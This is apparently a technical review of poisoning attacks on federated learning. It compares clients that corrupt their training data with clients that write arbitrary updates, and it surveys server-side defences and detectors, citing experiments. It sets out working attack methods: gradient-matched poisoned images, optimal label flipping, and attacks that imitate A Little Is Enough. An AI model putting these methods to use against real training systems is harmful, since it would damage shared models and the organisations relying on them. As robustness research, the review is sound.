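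In cross-silo learning, every client receives every global model. But Mouri and colleagues argue that breaking into several well-defended organisations is extremely difficult, and XFED would require that too. If each of the 40 clients in their Fashion-MNIST experiments were an organisation, compromising a fifth of them would mean breaking into eight.

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues expect in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that a given phone will probably help train a given model only once. A phone that takes part only once can send an MPAF update, which needs only θ_t and a base model stored in the malware, but it cannot run XFED as described because it has no earlier model from which to calculate μ.

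## Whether corrupted samples can do what corrupted parameters do

MPAF, PoisonedFL and XFED need a client that can write its own update. An attacker that can only change the client's training data has to let the genuine software compute the update. Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the attack. Some argue that valid samples can produce only a limited range of updates, but others have shown that corrupted samples can do similar damage in some systems if the attacker knows enough about the training.

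Most comparisons can't settle whether corrupted samples can do what corrupted parameters do, because they vary several things at once. The model poisoner usually sees the current global model and creates a new attack every round, while the data poisoner has a fixed set of bad samples and no access to the model.

### Updates that no sample can produce

Consider a logistic model with one parameter, w. It gives an input x the probability σ(wx) = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) of belonging to class 1. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label y is 0 or 1. The gradient of the usual loss on one sample is

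(σ(wx) − y) · x

At w = 0, σ(wx) is 0.5 for every input, so no sample can have a gradient below −0.5 or above +0.5.

Suppose ten clients each send one gradient, and the server averages them and moves w the opposite way. Nine honest clients hold the sample x = 0.6 with label 1, so each sends −0.3. The worst sample the tenth client can use is x = 1 with label 0, which gives +0.5. The average is then

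(9 × (−0.3) + 0.5) / 10 = −0.22

so w still rises, about three-quarters as fast as it would with ten honest clients. A client that writes its own gradient can send +5.7 instead. The average becomes +0.3, and w falls as fast as it should have risen.

Extra samples don't help the data poisoner, because the client sends the average of their gradients, which can't be larger than the largest one. The attacker who corrupts parameters has an advantage only because it can send a larger gradient. If the server shortens every gradient longer than 0.5 to that length, the +5.7 becomes +0.5 and the two attackers do the same harm.

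The same limit exists in softmax regression, which extends the logistic model to several classes. The gradient on one sample is at most √2 times as long as the input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so its length is at most 28. Its gradient therefore can't be longer than about 40, whatever label it is given.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, use a limit of this kind to prove that even plain averaging can withstand mislabelled data. Training reaches a region where the squared length of the gradient is, on average, of the order of δ²A², where δ is the fraction of clients with poisoned labels and A is the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average. The guarantee fails if a client can write its own gradient, because it can then make A as large as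 it likes. In tests with ten clients, one of which mislabelled its data, plain averaging did worse than the robust rules when a softmax model learned from clients with similar data, but better than all of them when each client held a single class.

Deep networks have no such fixed limit, because the gradient also depends on the weights, which can grow. But samples still can't produce every gradient. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes the gradients an attacker can send as nested sets. The largest contains every vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. Inside it are the gradients that some input and label can produce, then those that a valid input and label can produce, and then those available to an attacker who may change only the labels of existing samples.

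### When matching a gradient requires the current model

A sample's gradient changes as the model learns. Suppose the attacker wants its client to send a gradient of +0.3, perhaps because anything larger would look suspicious. At w = 0, the sample x = 0.6 with label 0 produces that gradient. At w = 2, the same sample produces +0.46, and the attacker needs x ≈ 0.43 instead. The attacker therefore has to know w to choose a sample that produces the gradient it wants.

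An attacker that only wants to produce the largest possible gradient may not need to know the current model. In this example, the sample x = 1 with label 0 gives the largest positive gradient for any w from 0 upwards, so the attacker can prepare it before training begins. As the model learns and w rises from 0 to 2, the poisoned gradient grows from +0.5 to +0.88, while each honest gradient weakens from −0.3 to about −0.14. Training stops near w = 2.6, where the poisoned client's gradient cancels those of the nine honest clients. The model still classifies the honest clients' samples correctly at that point, giving the correct class a probability of about 83 per cent.

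The current model also matters less when the attacker can only flip labels. Changing a sample's label from 1 to 0 raises the gradient by exactly its input x, whatever the value of w. The attacker needs to know which direction is harmful, but it can then flip the labels of the samples with the largest inputs. In models with many parameters, the harmful direction changes during training, so an attacker that knows the current model can choose better labels.

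### A proof that the two attacks can be equivalent

The strongest theoretical case for data poisoning comes from Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a local model θ_n as well as a share in the global model, here called ρ. In one version, the system minimises

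Σ L(θ_n, D_n) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θ_n‖²

The first sum makes each local model fit its user's data, and the second keeps it close to the global model. In each round the server sends out ρ, and user n updates θ_n and returns the gradient of the penalty with respect to ρ:

g_n = 2λ(ρ − θ_n)

This message depends on the user's data only through θ_n. For any gradient g that an attacker might want to send, there is a local model that produces it, namely ρ − g/(2λ). The attacker just needs data that will train its client to that model. Farhadkhani and colleagues turn a gradient attack into a dataset in three steps:

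1. They take a gradient attack that moves the global model to a target θ*, with the attacker's gradient settling at a constant value g*.
2. They compute the local model θ_s = θ* − g*/(2λ), which produces g* once the global model has reached θ*.
3. They label enough inputs according to θ_s for the client's ordinary training to arrive close to θ_s.

Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their one-parameter models stay at 1, and the attacker wants a global model of −1, with λ = 1. At −1, each honest user sends 2(−1 − 1) = −4, so the attacker must send +40 to cancel their total of −40. Its local model must therefore be −1 − 40/2 = −21. As a check, the global model settles at the average of the local models under the squared penalty, and the average of ten 1s and one −21 is −1.

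In linear regression, where the model predicts θx, an attacker can do with a single corrupted sample what it could do with corrupted parameters. In one example, an input of 40 with an answer of −841 is enough. An honest user's sample might have an input of 1 and an answer of 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that such a corrupted sample always exists, but its input grows in proportion to the number of users and its answer in proportion to the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers might catch it. The attacker can use inputs of ordinary size instead, but then the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of users.

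### What the equivalence requires

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to a given target if and only if some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wants. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and a system in which any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the model they prefer, whatever the others do. They prove that linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. They acknowledge that deep networks generally do not, though the theory can cover the last layer of a network if the other layers are fixed.

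The theorem also places no limit on the number of poisoned samples. In ordinary federated averaging, each client starts every round from θ_t and takes a limited number of steps, so extra data can't pull its model as far as the attacker likes. A personalised system keeps the local model between rounds or trains it fully each time, so a large dataset can hold it at an extreme value such as −21.

The equivalence means that the two attacks can do equal harm, but that harm need not be great. If the penalty is λ‖ρ − θ_n‖ instead of its square, no plausible message can have a norm greater than λ. The theorem still applies, but this bound also limits the attacker that writes gradients.

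Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a linear classifier. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted a model that labels 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on. Its gradient attack succeeded under the squared penalty and failed under the unsquared one. Under the squared penalty, 2,000 poisoned samples were also enough to impose the wrong labels, even though the honest users had 60,000 images in total. The attacker created inputs near the boundaries between classes, where labels are most informative about the model, and labelled them according to θ_s.

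Many of these inputs had pixel values outside the valid range, so a simple check could reject them. The researchers report that a version with valid pixels was equally effective but needed far more samples. The fraction of poisoned data was small, but the attacker controlled one in eleven users.

The attacker's dataset is fixed, but designing it requires computing g*, and for that the attacker has to know the sum of the honest users' gradients at the target. In the gradient attack, the attacker works out this sum during training from successive global models. The theorem therefore shows that a fixed dataset can be enough, but not that an attacker could find it without seeing the global model.

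Farhadkhani and colleagues present their result as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who considered it unrealistic for ordinary users to send arbitrary updates. It is a good answer for the personalised systems in the theorem, but less convincing for training like Gboard's, where clients train neural networks for a few passes and a server can cap the number of samples.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

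*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) made the comparison fairer by giving both attackers the same knowledge and the same number of chances to attack. Each knows the current weights, the server's aggregation rule and how the server updates the model. Neither sees the honest samples in the current batch, but each has other data from the same distribution. At every training step, one attacker adds malicious gradients to the batch and the other adds malicious images.

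To design the images, they borrowed gradient inversion, a method that researchers had developed to study privacy. A privacy attacker sees the gradient that a client computed on a private image, and searches for an image that would produce the same gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues instead start from a gradient that would harm the model. At each training step, the attacker

1. computes honest gradients on its own data,
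2. uses them to choose a malicious gradient,
3. adjusts the pixels of its poisoned images, a little at a time, to bring their average gradient closer to the malicious one, and
4. after each adjustment, moves any invalid pixel value back into the permitted range.

The privacy attacker knows that a matching image exists, because a real image produced the gradient, but the poisoner can't be sure that any image would produce the gradient they want. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), while the main network in the experiments has 1.6 million parameters. It would take about 520 images to match the number of parameters, and even then some gradients might be impossible to produce.

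Bouaziz and colleagues imitated three attacks. Gradient ascent is meant to make the combined gradient point directly away from the honest one, and the orthogonal attack is meant to make it point at a right angle to the honest one so that training stalls. In the third attack, A Little Is Enough, the number of standard deviations, z, is chosen to move the server's result as far as possible. With plain averaging, a bigger z always moves the average further, so this rule sets no largest z. The experiments must therefore have used a limit that the definition leaves out.

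### Where the images matched the gradients and where they did not

Under plain averaging, all three direct gradient attacks reduced CIFAR10 accuracy to about 10 per cent, the same as random guessing, when only 1 per cent of the messages were malicious. This happened with both ordinary gradient descent and Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

In one case, the poisoned images were nearly as effective as corrupted parameters. With ordinary gradient descent and 1 per cent poisoned samples, the images that imitated A Little Is Enough made three of four runs diverge, so that the model's parameters ran out of control. Every poisoned image had valid pixel values. With the same share of poisoned samples, the images that imitated the other two attacks slowed training slightly at most.

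The difference between the three attacks may come from their aims. If z is large, A Little Is Enough requires a very long gradient, so the search favours images that produce one. The other two attacks are defined by the direction of the combined gradient, so extra length doesn't help once the search has found that direction.

With Adam, the gap between attacking with gradients and attacking with images was large. The table gives the main network's best validation accuracy and, for the attack with images, the epoch (pass through the training data) in which the network reached it. Without an attack, accuracy was 67.1 per cent in epoch 4.

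| Malicious share | Gradient ascent, direct | Gradient ascent, images | A Little Is Enough, direct | A Little Is Enough, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 66.4% (epoch 5) | 10.2% | 66.3% (epoch 6) |
| 5% | 9.8% | 66.5% (epoch 7) | 10.3% | 66.3% (epoch 7) |
| 10% | 10.0% | 63.6% (epoch 19) | 10.1% | 65.7% (epoch 10) |
| 20% | 10.0% | 61.2% (epoch 34) | 10.2% | 62.1% (epoch 22) |

Even with a fifth of the samples poisoned, the images lowered accuracy by only about 5 or 6 points, though they made training take several times as long. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam rescales the combined gradient, which keeps training from diverging abruptly. A direct attacker can probably still succeed because its gradient is large enough to set the direction of the average, and rescaling leaves that direction largely under the attacker's control. Poisoned images seem unable to outweigh the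 honest samples this way.

Adam did not protect every network. When Bouaziz and colleagues used it to train small vision transformers, the images that imitated gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack reduced the model's accuracy to chance, though only when a much higher share of samples was poisoned.

They also tested Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10 per cent malicious messages. Accuracy fell drastically when 5 per cent of the images were poisoned to imitate A Little Is Enough. Multi-Krum accepted about 91 per cent of the gradients from these images, compared with 0.02 per cent from images that imitated gradient ascent. But accepted gradients did not always damage the model, and overall Multi-Krum made it more robust to poisoned images.

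Restricting the images weakened the attack further. The attack did the most damage when pixels could take any value, less when the values had to be valid, and the least when each poisoned image had to stay very close to a genuine one. Keeping the best model from the run also limited the harm, because some runs learned normally for a while before they collapsed.

### Several training steps between messages

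In these experiments, the learner computes one gradient per batch, and the attacker sees the new weights and supplies new images before the next step. A federated client usually takes many steps before it returns an update, so an attacker that can only corrupt its data could choose new samples at most once per round. Images whose gradient matches a malicious gradient at θ_t will no longer match it after the client's first step.

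In the logistic example, suppose a client starts at w = 0 and takes five steps with a learning rate of 1, each on the sample x = 1 with label 0. The first step lowers w by 0.5, but the gradient shrinks as the client's model fits the false label. The resulting update is about −1.60, whereas five steps as large as the first would give −2.5. An honest client that takes five steps on its own sample sends an update of about +1.26.

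When a client takes several training steps between messages, a white-box attacker can simulate them all from θ_t. This is possible but harder than matching a single gradient, and the attacker may not know the random order in which the client will use the samples. The extra steps could also help the attacker, since the samples can move the model again at each step. Bouaziz and colleagues' results don't show which effect is stronger, because their learner never takes several steps between messages.

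Bouaziz and colleagues also put poisoned images in every batch, whereas a server that samples its clients may pick a malicious one only occasionally. By the time it does, the samples the attacker prepared for an earlier round may be out of date. If the attacker can't see θ_t at all, it has to choose its samples with a surrogate model.

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes an online and an offline version of gradient matching. In the online version, the attacker trains a poisoned model from the global model it has just received, then creates samples whose gradients point towards the poisoned model. In the offline version, the attacker obtains the poisoned model before federated training begins, which avoids communication during training, but the direction from the current global model to the poisoned model still changes from round to round.

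### Flipping labels with knowledge of the model

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi give the attacker even less control over its data. It can change some labels, but it can't change the inputs or add samples. However, they assume it knows the model and the honest gradient, and can choose new labels in every round.

For softmax regression, they found the best possible choice of labels for a single round. The honest gradient has a row for each class. For each of its samples, the attacker finds the class whose row has the largest inner product with the input x (the sum of the products of their entries). Assigning the sample to that class does the most to turn the combined gradient against the honest one. The attacker relabels samples in order of how much it gains from each change, largest first, until it has used up its budget.

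This rule is optimal for one step under plain averaging, but it may not cause the most damage over a whole run. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that it did considerably more harm than random flips with the same budget, and that it could severely reduce accuracy or destabilise training with only 5 per cent of all labels changed. Malicious clients send the same kind of message whether the flips are random or chosen, so the difference must come from knowing the model and the honest gradient.

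They also found that access to more samples could help an attacker more than being able to change a larger fraction of them. Suppose that inputs in the one-parameter example are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker that has 10 samples and flips all their labels raises each sample's gradient by about 0.5 on average. An attacker that has 50 samples and flips only the 10 with the largest inputs raises the gradient of each flipped sample by about 0.9 on average. Both flip 10 labels, but controlling five times as much data would usually mean compromising many more clients.

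El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that chosen label flips were nearly as effective as the A Little Is Enough attack against the median and the trimmed mean. This is understandable, since these rules prevent an attacker from gaining by sending an enormous gradient. But the attacker in these experiments can read the honest gradient for the current round, which a malicious client would not normally learn from the server.

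### Poisoned data from generative models

*PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for data that will mislead the global model without producing conspicuous updates. The malicious clients train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in stages. An adjustable "poisoning vector" steers it towards samples that resemble the originals but damage the global model. The clients then train on these samples in the ordinary way, and can't alter the training program or the update.

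They tested seven attacks against eleven defences on five datasets, and report that their method lowered accuracy more than earlier ones and looked less unusual to the server. They argue that earlier generators can be detected because their outputs are too alike. This is evidence that data poisoners can improve without writing updates directly. It is weaker evidence about whether they can match model poisoners. Testing that would require a comparison with an attacker that has the same clients and knowledge but also controls the update.

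Such comparisons are rare partly because the two kinds of attack usually have different aims. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes data poisoning in federated learning as mostly targeted and model poisoning as mostly untargeted. Because backdoor attackers try to preserve general accuracy, their results are weak evidence of how much corrupted samples could reduce it.

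### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Two later theoretical papers compare the attacks when the server uses a robust rule. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, found no difference in the error that an optimal server must accept. For a class of smooth losses, they prove that f poisoned clients out of n can force an error of the order of

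(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then show that a trimmed mean combined with momentum, which averages each client's gradients over time, keeps the error to the same order even when the f clients may send anything. The server therefore doesn't give up much by preparing for the stronger attacker.

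Part of this proof uses the problem of estimating an average, where a malicious client may draw its samples from any distribution. This problem therefore lacks the limit on valid inputs that made the data poisoner so weak in the logistic example.

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found a difference in how well the model generalises. They measured stability by how much the trained model's loss on any given sample can change when one honest training sample changes. An unstable model may fit the honest clients' training data and still do badly on new data. For smooth convex losses and a rule that averages the n − f most consistent gradients, they proved that data poisoning adds instability of the order of f/(n − f), while arbitrary gradients can add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) once at least a third of the clients are malicious.

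With 15 clients, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1 if 5 are malicious, and about 0.88 and 2.65 if 7 are. In a small simulation with 15 clients, the arbitrary gradients also did more harm at lower malicious shares, but Boudou and colleagues have not proved that the gap at those shares is more than a constant factor.

The two papers are compatible because the first is about how well the server can minimise the loss, while the second is about how well the resulting model generalises to new data. Honest clients also draw new samples at every step in the first paper, whereas they have fixed datasets in the second.

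Boudou and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Poisoned samples still produce gradients of a well-behaved loss, whose length can't exceed some maximum C, and the data poisoner has to choose its dataset before training starts. The limit on length appears to matter more in their proof. If poisoned clients could change their data every round, the f/(n − f) term would at most double, because two gradients no longer than C can't differ by more than 2C. The arbitrary attack relies on exceeding C. When 5 of 15 clients are malicious, those 5 send gradients of length 2C, which no sample could produce.

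### What accounts for the gap

Under plain averaging, whether the attacker corrupts parameters or samples matters most. In the logistic example, a client that sends +5.7 in every round drives w down without end, without looking at the model. The best-informed data poisoner can't do better than the sample x = 1 with label 0, which leaves w near 2.6. Knowledge and repetition add nothing to either attack in this example. In Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments with Adam, the gap between the two attackers was more than 50 points, even though they had the same knowledge and the same number of chances.

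The three diverging runs with ordinary gradient descent are the main evidence that corrupted samples can do what corrupted parameters do. Bouaziz and colleagues note that in earlier data poisoning, where attackers prepared their samples only once, the accuracy of neural networks fell only slightly. Repeated access to the weights probably explains much of the difference, though the earlier studies also used different networks and methods.

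When the server limits the size of updates, an attacker that writes its own update loses its main advantage over one that corrupts its data. It can still choose any direction, but the two attacks are likely to be closer in effect. Results with the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum support this, although in all of them the data poisoner is assumed to know the current model and to be able to change its data at every step. No one appears to have published an experiment that separately varies the form of the message, the access to the model and the number of new attacks in the same federated system.

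A server could impose some of these restrictions itself. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a client's inputs lie in a permitted range and that its updates come from a dataset it committed to at the start. This would prevent the client from sending arbitrary updates or choosing new samples each round, whereas attestation of the training program would prevent only arbitrary updates.

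## Whether the server can tell an attack from unusual honest data

Suppose ten clients each send an update for one parameter. Seven send +1 and three send −1. If the three are honest and hold rare data, such as text in a minority language, the server should average all ten updates, which gives 0.4. If the three are malicious, it should ignore their updates, which gives 1.0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.7, which is off by 0.3 in either case.

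Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that a "weird"-looking update may come from an attacker, in which case the server should ignore it, or from a client with unrepresentative data, which would make it especially valuable.

A third possibility is that three of the seven clients sending +1 are malicious and are copying honest clients. The honest clients are then four at +1 and three at −1, and their average is about 0.14. Across all three cases, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.57, which can be wrong by up to 0.43. The benchmark *SoK* includes an attack of this kind, called Mimic, in which malicious clients copy one honest client's update and so give its data too much weight. In its tests, Mimic lowered average accuracy from 95.1 to 93.7 per cent on MNIST digits and from 71.2 to 65.5 per cent on CIFAR10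 photographs.

### How much error the ambiguity forces

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how different honest clients may be. Suppose that a fraction δ of the clients sends a value at a distance D from the value that all the others send. The average with these clients and the average without them are δD apart, so the server can be wrong by at least δD/2. If all the clients are honest, the variance of their updates is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)D². Putting the two together, the squared error that the server must risk is

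δζ² / (4(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.3 and D = 2, as in the example, ζ² is 0.84 and the formula gives 0.09, the square of 0.3. The squared error is proportional to the variance and, for small δ, roughly proportional to the malicious share. The number of clients doesn't appear in the formula, so recruiting more of them doesn't reduce this error.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi turn this argument into a theorem about training. When honest clients have different data and some clients are malicious, no method is guaranteed to reach the best model, no matter how many gradients it uses or how long it runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a similar lower bound. It constructs two training problems that have different best models but for which a robust aggregation rule returns the same results, so any method must fail on at least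 one of them. The bound that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for data poisoning depends in the same way on heterogeneity and the share of malicious clients.

These bounds assume that ζ² has some ceiling. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) points out that meaningful guarantees are impossible without a limit on heterogeneity, and that a fixed ceiling may not exist even in least-squares regression. For example, if two clients fit the model θx to one sample each, with inputs 1 and 3, their gradients grow like θ and 9θ, so the gap between them has no upper limit. The paper therefore uses a looser condition, which lets the differences grow with the honest gradient:

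average of ‖∇L_i − ∇L‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L‖²

Here L_i is the loss of honest client i, L is the average loss of the honest clients, and G and B are constants.

The looser condition lowers the share of malicious clients that a server can tolerate. Suppose seven clients send a gradient of 0 and three send a gradient of K. If the three that send K are malicious, the honest gradients are all 0 and training is finished. If three of the seven that send 0 are malicious instead, the honest average is 3K/7, and the variance of the honest gradients is 4/3 times the square of that average. When B² is 4/3, the condition allows both cases for any K, so the server can't tell a finished model from one that is arbitrarily far from finished. In general, this happens once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is 30 per cent here. With B = 0, the limit is one half.

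Heterogeneity also makes some rules easier to attack. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that a rule such as Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, may select an attack positioned between groups of honest clients as if it were their consensus. Suppose four honest clients send (1, 0), four send (−1, 0), and two malicious ones send (0, 0.5). Krum selects the update with the lowest score, which is a malicious one here because the malicious updates score 6.25 and the honest ones 6.5. The selected update changes the second parameter, which all the honest updates leave unchanged.

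### Trusted data at the server

The lower bounds apply to a server that has nothing except the updates. The most direct remedy is to give it some data of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset and train on it in every round, starting from θ_t like any client. This gives a reference update, Δ_0. The server scores each client by the angle between its update and the reference:

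S_k = max(0, cos(Δ_k, Δ_0))

The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The server then rescales every update to the length of Δ_0 and averages them, using the scores as weights.

In an example with two parameters, seven honest clients send (1, 0) and three honest clients with rare data send (0, 1). If the server's data have the same mix as the clients' data, Δ_0 points along (0.7, 0.3). The common updates then score 0.92 and the rare ones 0.39, so the three clients with rare data get about 16 per cent of the weight instead of 30. If the server's data contain none of the rare kind, Δ_0 points along (1, 0) and those three clients get no weight. Malicious clients that send (−1, 0) get no weight in either case. The server can easily recognise an outright reversal, but whether it accepts updates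 from unusual honest data depends on whether its own data include that kind.

Cao, Fang and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with a large fraction of clients malicious and the attacker adapted to the defence. They report that it could still train models as good as those plain averaging produces without an attack. In later tests, the PoisonedFL attack defeated FLTrust for Xie and colleagues but not for Mouri and colleagues.

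The main objection is that the server may be unable to get suitable data, since federated learning exists because the data are private. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that the server's data match the clients' overall distribution. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* builds on earlier work in which the server also trains on its own data, which can help even when they are few and differ from the clients' data. In that method, the server's data influence the model directly, and a robust rule handles the clients' updates.

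*FedGraM* requires only one sample per class. The server runs these samples through the early layers of each client's model, which turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It scales the embeddings to length 1 and computes the cosine between each pair of classes. A good model keeps the classes apart, so its cosines are low. The server puts the cosines in a table called a Gram matrix and uses the matrix's norm as the client's score. For two classes, the norm is 1.41 if the embeddings are at right angles and 1.90 if they nearly coincide, with a cosine of 0.9. The server discards the 30 per cent of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

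The researchers tested this with 500 clients, 50 of which took part in each round. On CIFAR10 with moderately varied data and 15 per cent of the clients malicious, the best accuracy during training was 73 to 74 per cent under three well-known attacks, compared with 49 to 58 per cent for the trimmed mean. Results were also good when each client's data came mostly from a few classes. But the server always discards the same share of models. If five of the 50 models in a round are malicious, it discards at least ten of the 45 honest ones, or 22 per cent. The score also ignores the final layers, which turn embeddings into decisions. An attacker who knew this could train the early layers honestly and corrupt only the final ones.

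One suggestion is that a data owner acting as the server supplies the samples, and another is that all the clients contribute them. The second option would let a malicious client help choose the data used to judge it.

### A client's record over many rounds

A server that sees the same clients repeatedly can compare each client's model with that client's earlier ones. FLDetector, as Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *No Vandalism*, predicts the model each client will send and measures how far the actual model is from the prediction. It averages this distance over several rounds, groups the clients by their averages, and removes the group with the larger averages. This suits the ten-client example, because an honest client with rare data may send models that are far from the other clients' but consistent with its own earlier ones.

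Some attackers are equally consistent. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* notes that checks of this kind may fail against data poisoning, particularly when clients' data vary. A client that trains properly on the same mislabelled samples in every round behaves exactly like an honest client whose data really look like that, so the server cannot tell the two apart from a record of their updates, however long. Such a record can only expose clients whose updates no fixed dataset could produce.

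*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) instead monitors each client's loss and flags clients whose losses stop falling or jump abruptly. The detector keeps clients flagged for a short time, so that an attacker can't escape by behaving well for one round, and later restores trust in those that remain stable. On MNIST with varied data, the final accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for plain averaging under the same attack. The attack manipulated losses, which the detector is designed to catch, so the test provides little evidence about attackers that keep their losses steady.

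*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) builds the record from the whole population. During an initial phase assumed to be free of attackers, the server measures how similar honest updates usually are and fits a bell curve to the results. It later rejects updates outside the normal range. The method relies on trusted rounds instead of trusted data, so an attacker present from the start can influence what counts as normal. It targets attacks that make the model confuse one class with another, so its results don't show how well it would handle untargeted poisoning.

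FoolsGold, another defence that uses past rounds, makes the opposite assumption from Krum. It treats clients as suspicious when their updates are too alike, assuming that honest clients have different data and an attacker's clients share a goal. In *SoK*, its average accuracy under model poisoning on MNIST with varied data was 81 per cent when clients took one training step per round, but 42 per cent when they trained for several passes. On CIFAR10 it didn't run properly with its default settings.

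Methods that track individual clients need them to return, so they suit organisations better than phones, which may take part only once.

### Signals from compression

Clients often compress their updates before sending them. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses the effects of compression to look for attacks. In its method, CRAFT, the server decompresses each update, brings the updates to a common scale, and compresses them again under its own control. It then records the relative error that compression causes, the change in direction, the mean squared error, the change in the number of near-zero entries, and the reduction in size. Clients whose measurements lie far from those of the majority get less weight in a weighted median.

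Shome and Eiers acknowledge that compression cannot add information to an update, but it can make a difference easier to see. They also argue that an attack too small to alter the five figures is unlikely to do much harm, but small shifts in a constant direction can add up.

CRAFT was tested with 25 clients, nine of them malicious, on three datasets and against six attacks. It had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best rule in the others. But all the clients had similar data, so the experiments don't show whether a client with rare data would also have unusual compression figures, which seems quite possible.

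### A detector built from past global models

Dou and colleagues try to give the server a test dataset without asking anyone for data. Their detector, SafeFL, works in four steps:

1. In the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into groups by similarity, averages only the largest group, and saves each resulting global model.
2. It creates 100 artificial samples. To do so, it picks a saved model, trains it for 15 steps on the samples, and compares the result with the global model saved 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the samples and their labels to make the two models more alike, and repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times with different starting points.
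3. In every later round, it measures the loss of each client's model on the artificial samples.
4. It sorts the clients into groups by loss, keeps the largest group, and averages its models.

The samples need not look like real data. They only have to produce different losses for honest and malicious models.

In the main tests, 30 per cent of the clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. There were 100 clients each for CIFAR10 and STL-10, which are sets of photographs, and 300 for FEMNIST, a set of handwriting samples. Half of the photographs in each class went to one group of clients and the rest were spread evenly over the other groups, so the data varied moderately between clients. The FEMNIST data vary naturally because each person writes differently.

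The next table gives error rates under Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean, the main untargeted attack in these tests. The labels on the two error columns appear to be swapped in the published version, so this table switches them back. With 30 per cent of clients malicious, overall accuracy must equal 1 − 0.7 × (share of honest clients excluded) − 0.3 × (share of malicious clients accepted), and the published figures fit this formula only if the labels are switched.

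| Detector | CIFAR10, honest excluded | CIFAR10, malicious accepted | FEMNIST, honest excluded | FEMNIST, malicious accepted | STL-10, honest excluded | STL-10, malicious accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 28% | 9% | 26% | 16% | 28% | 9% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 2% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 9% |
| FLTrust | 15% | 16% | 26% | 3% | 14% | 20% |
| SafeFL | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

In tests on five datasets with only honest clients, FLAME excluded 35 to 44 per cent of the clients in an average round, FLDetector 32 to 48 per cent, and FLTrust 11 to 25 per cent. SafeFL excluded at most 2 per cent. Even an operator that is rarely attacked would lose honest clients' updates to these exclusions all the time.

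Another version of SafeFL excludes every client whose loss is above the median. Dou and colleagues state that it flags half of the clients in each round, but report that it classified 94 per cent of clients correctly on CIFAR10 when there was no attack. These statements cannot both be true, because if every client is honest, flagging half of them misclassifies half. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about the other figures too.

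SafeFL also favours the majority in the ten-client example. In the first step, the seven clients that send +1 form the largest group, so the saved models and the artificial samples reflect only their data. The other three are then likely to have higher losses, whether or not they are honest. The server cannot use a dataset made from the clients' own updates to determine which of those clients were honest. The low error rates suggest that honest clients in these tests were similar enough to form one group. An average error of 5 per cent could also hide a serious problem if the server excludes the same clients with rare data in every round.

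Dou and colleagues assume the attacker knows every client's model and the aggregation rule, and they include an attack they call adaptive. But they took that attack from earlier work, and they don't mention the artificial samples when they describe what the attacker knows. A harder test would be an attacker that designs its updates to have an ordinary loss on such samples. It could probably make a similar set from the global models it receives, as Xie and colleagues did, since a client that takes part in every round receives nearly the same series of models that the server saves.

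In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) designed a server that switches between existing rules without knowing the attack or the number of malicious clients. To test their own work, they also designed an attack, Trapsetter, which leads the model to a nearby set of parameters that performs poorly. Trapsetter lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than other leading attacks. They conclude that existing defences should not be considered secure.

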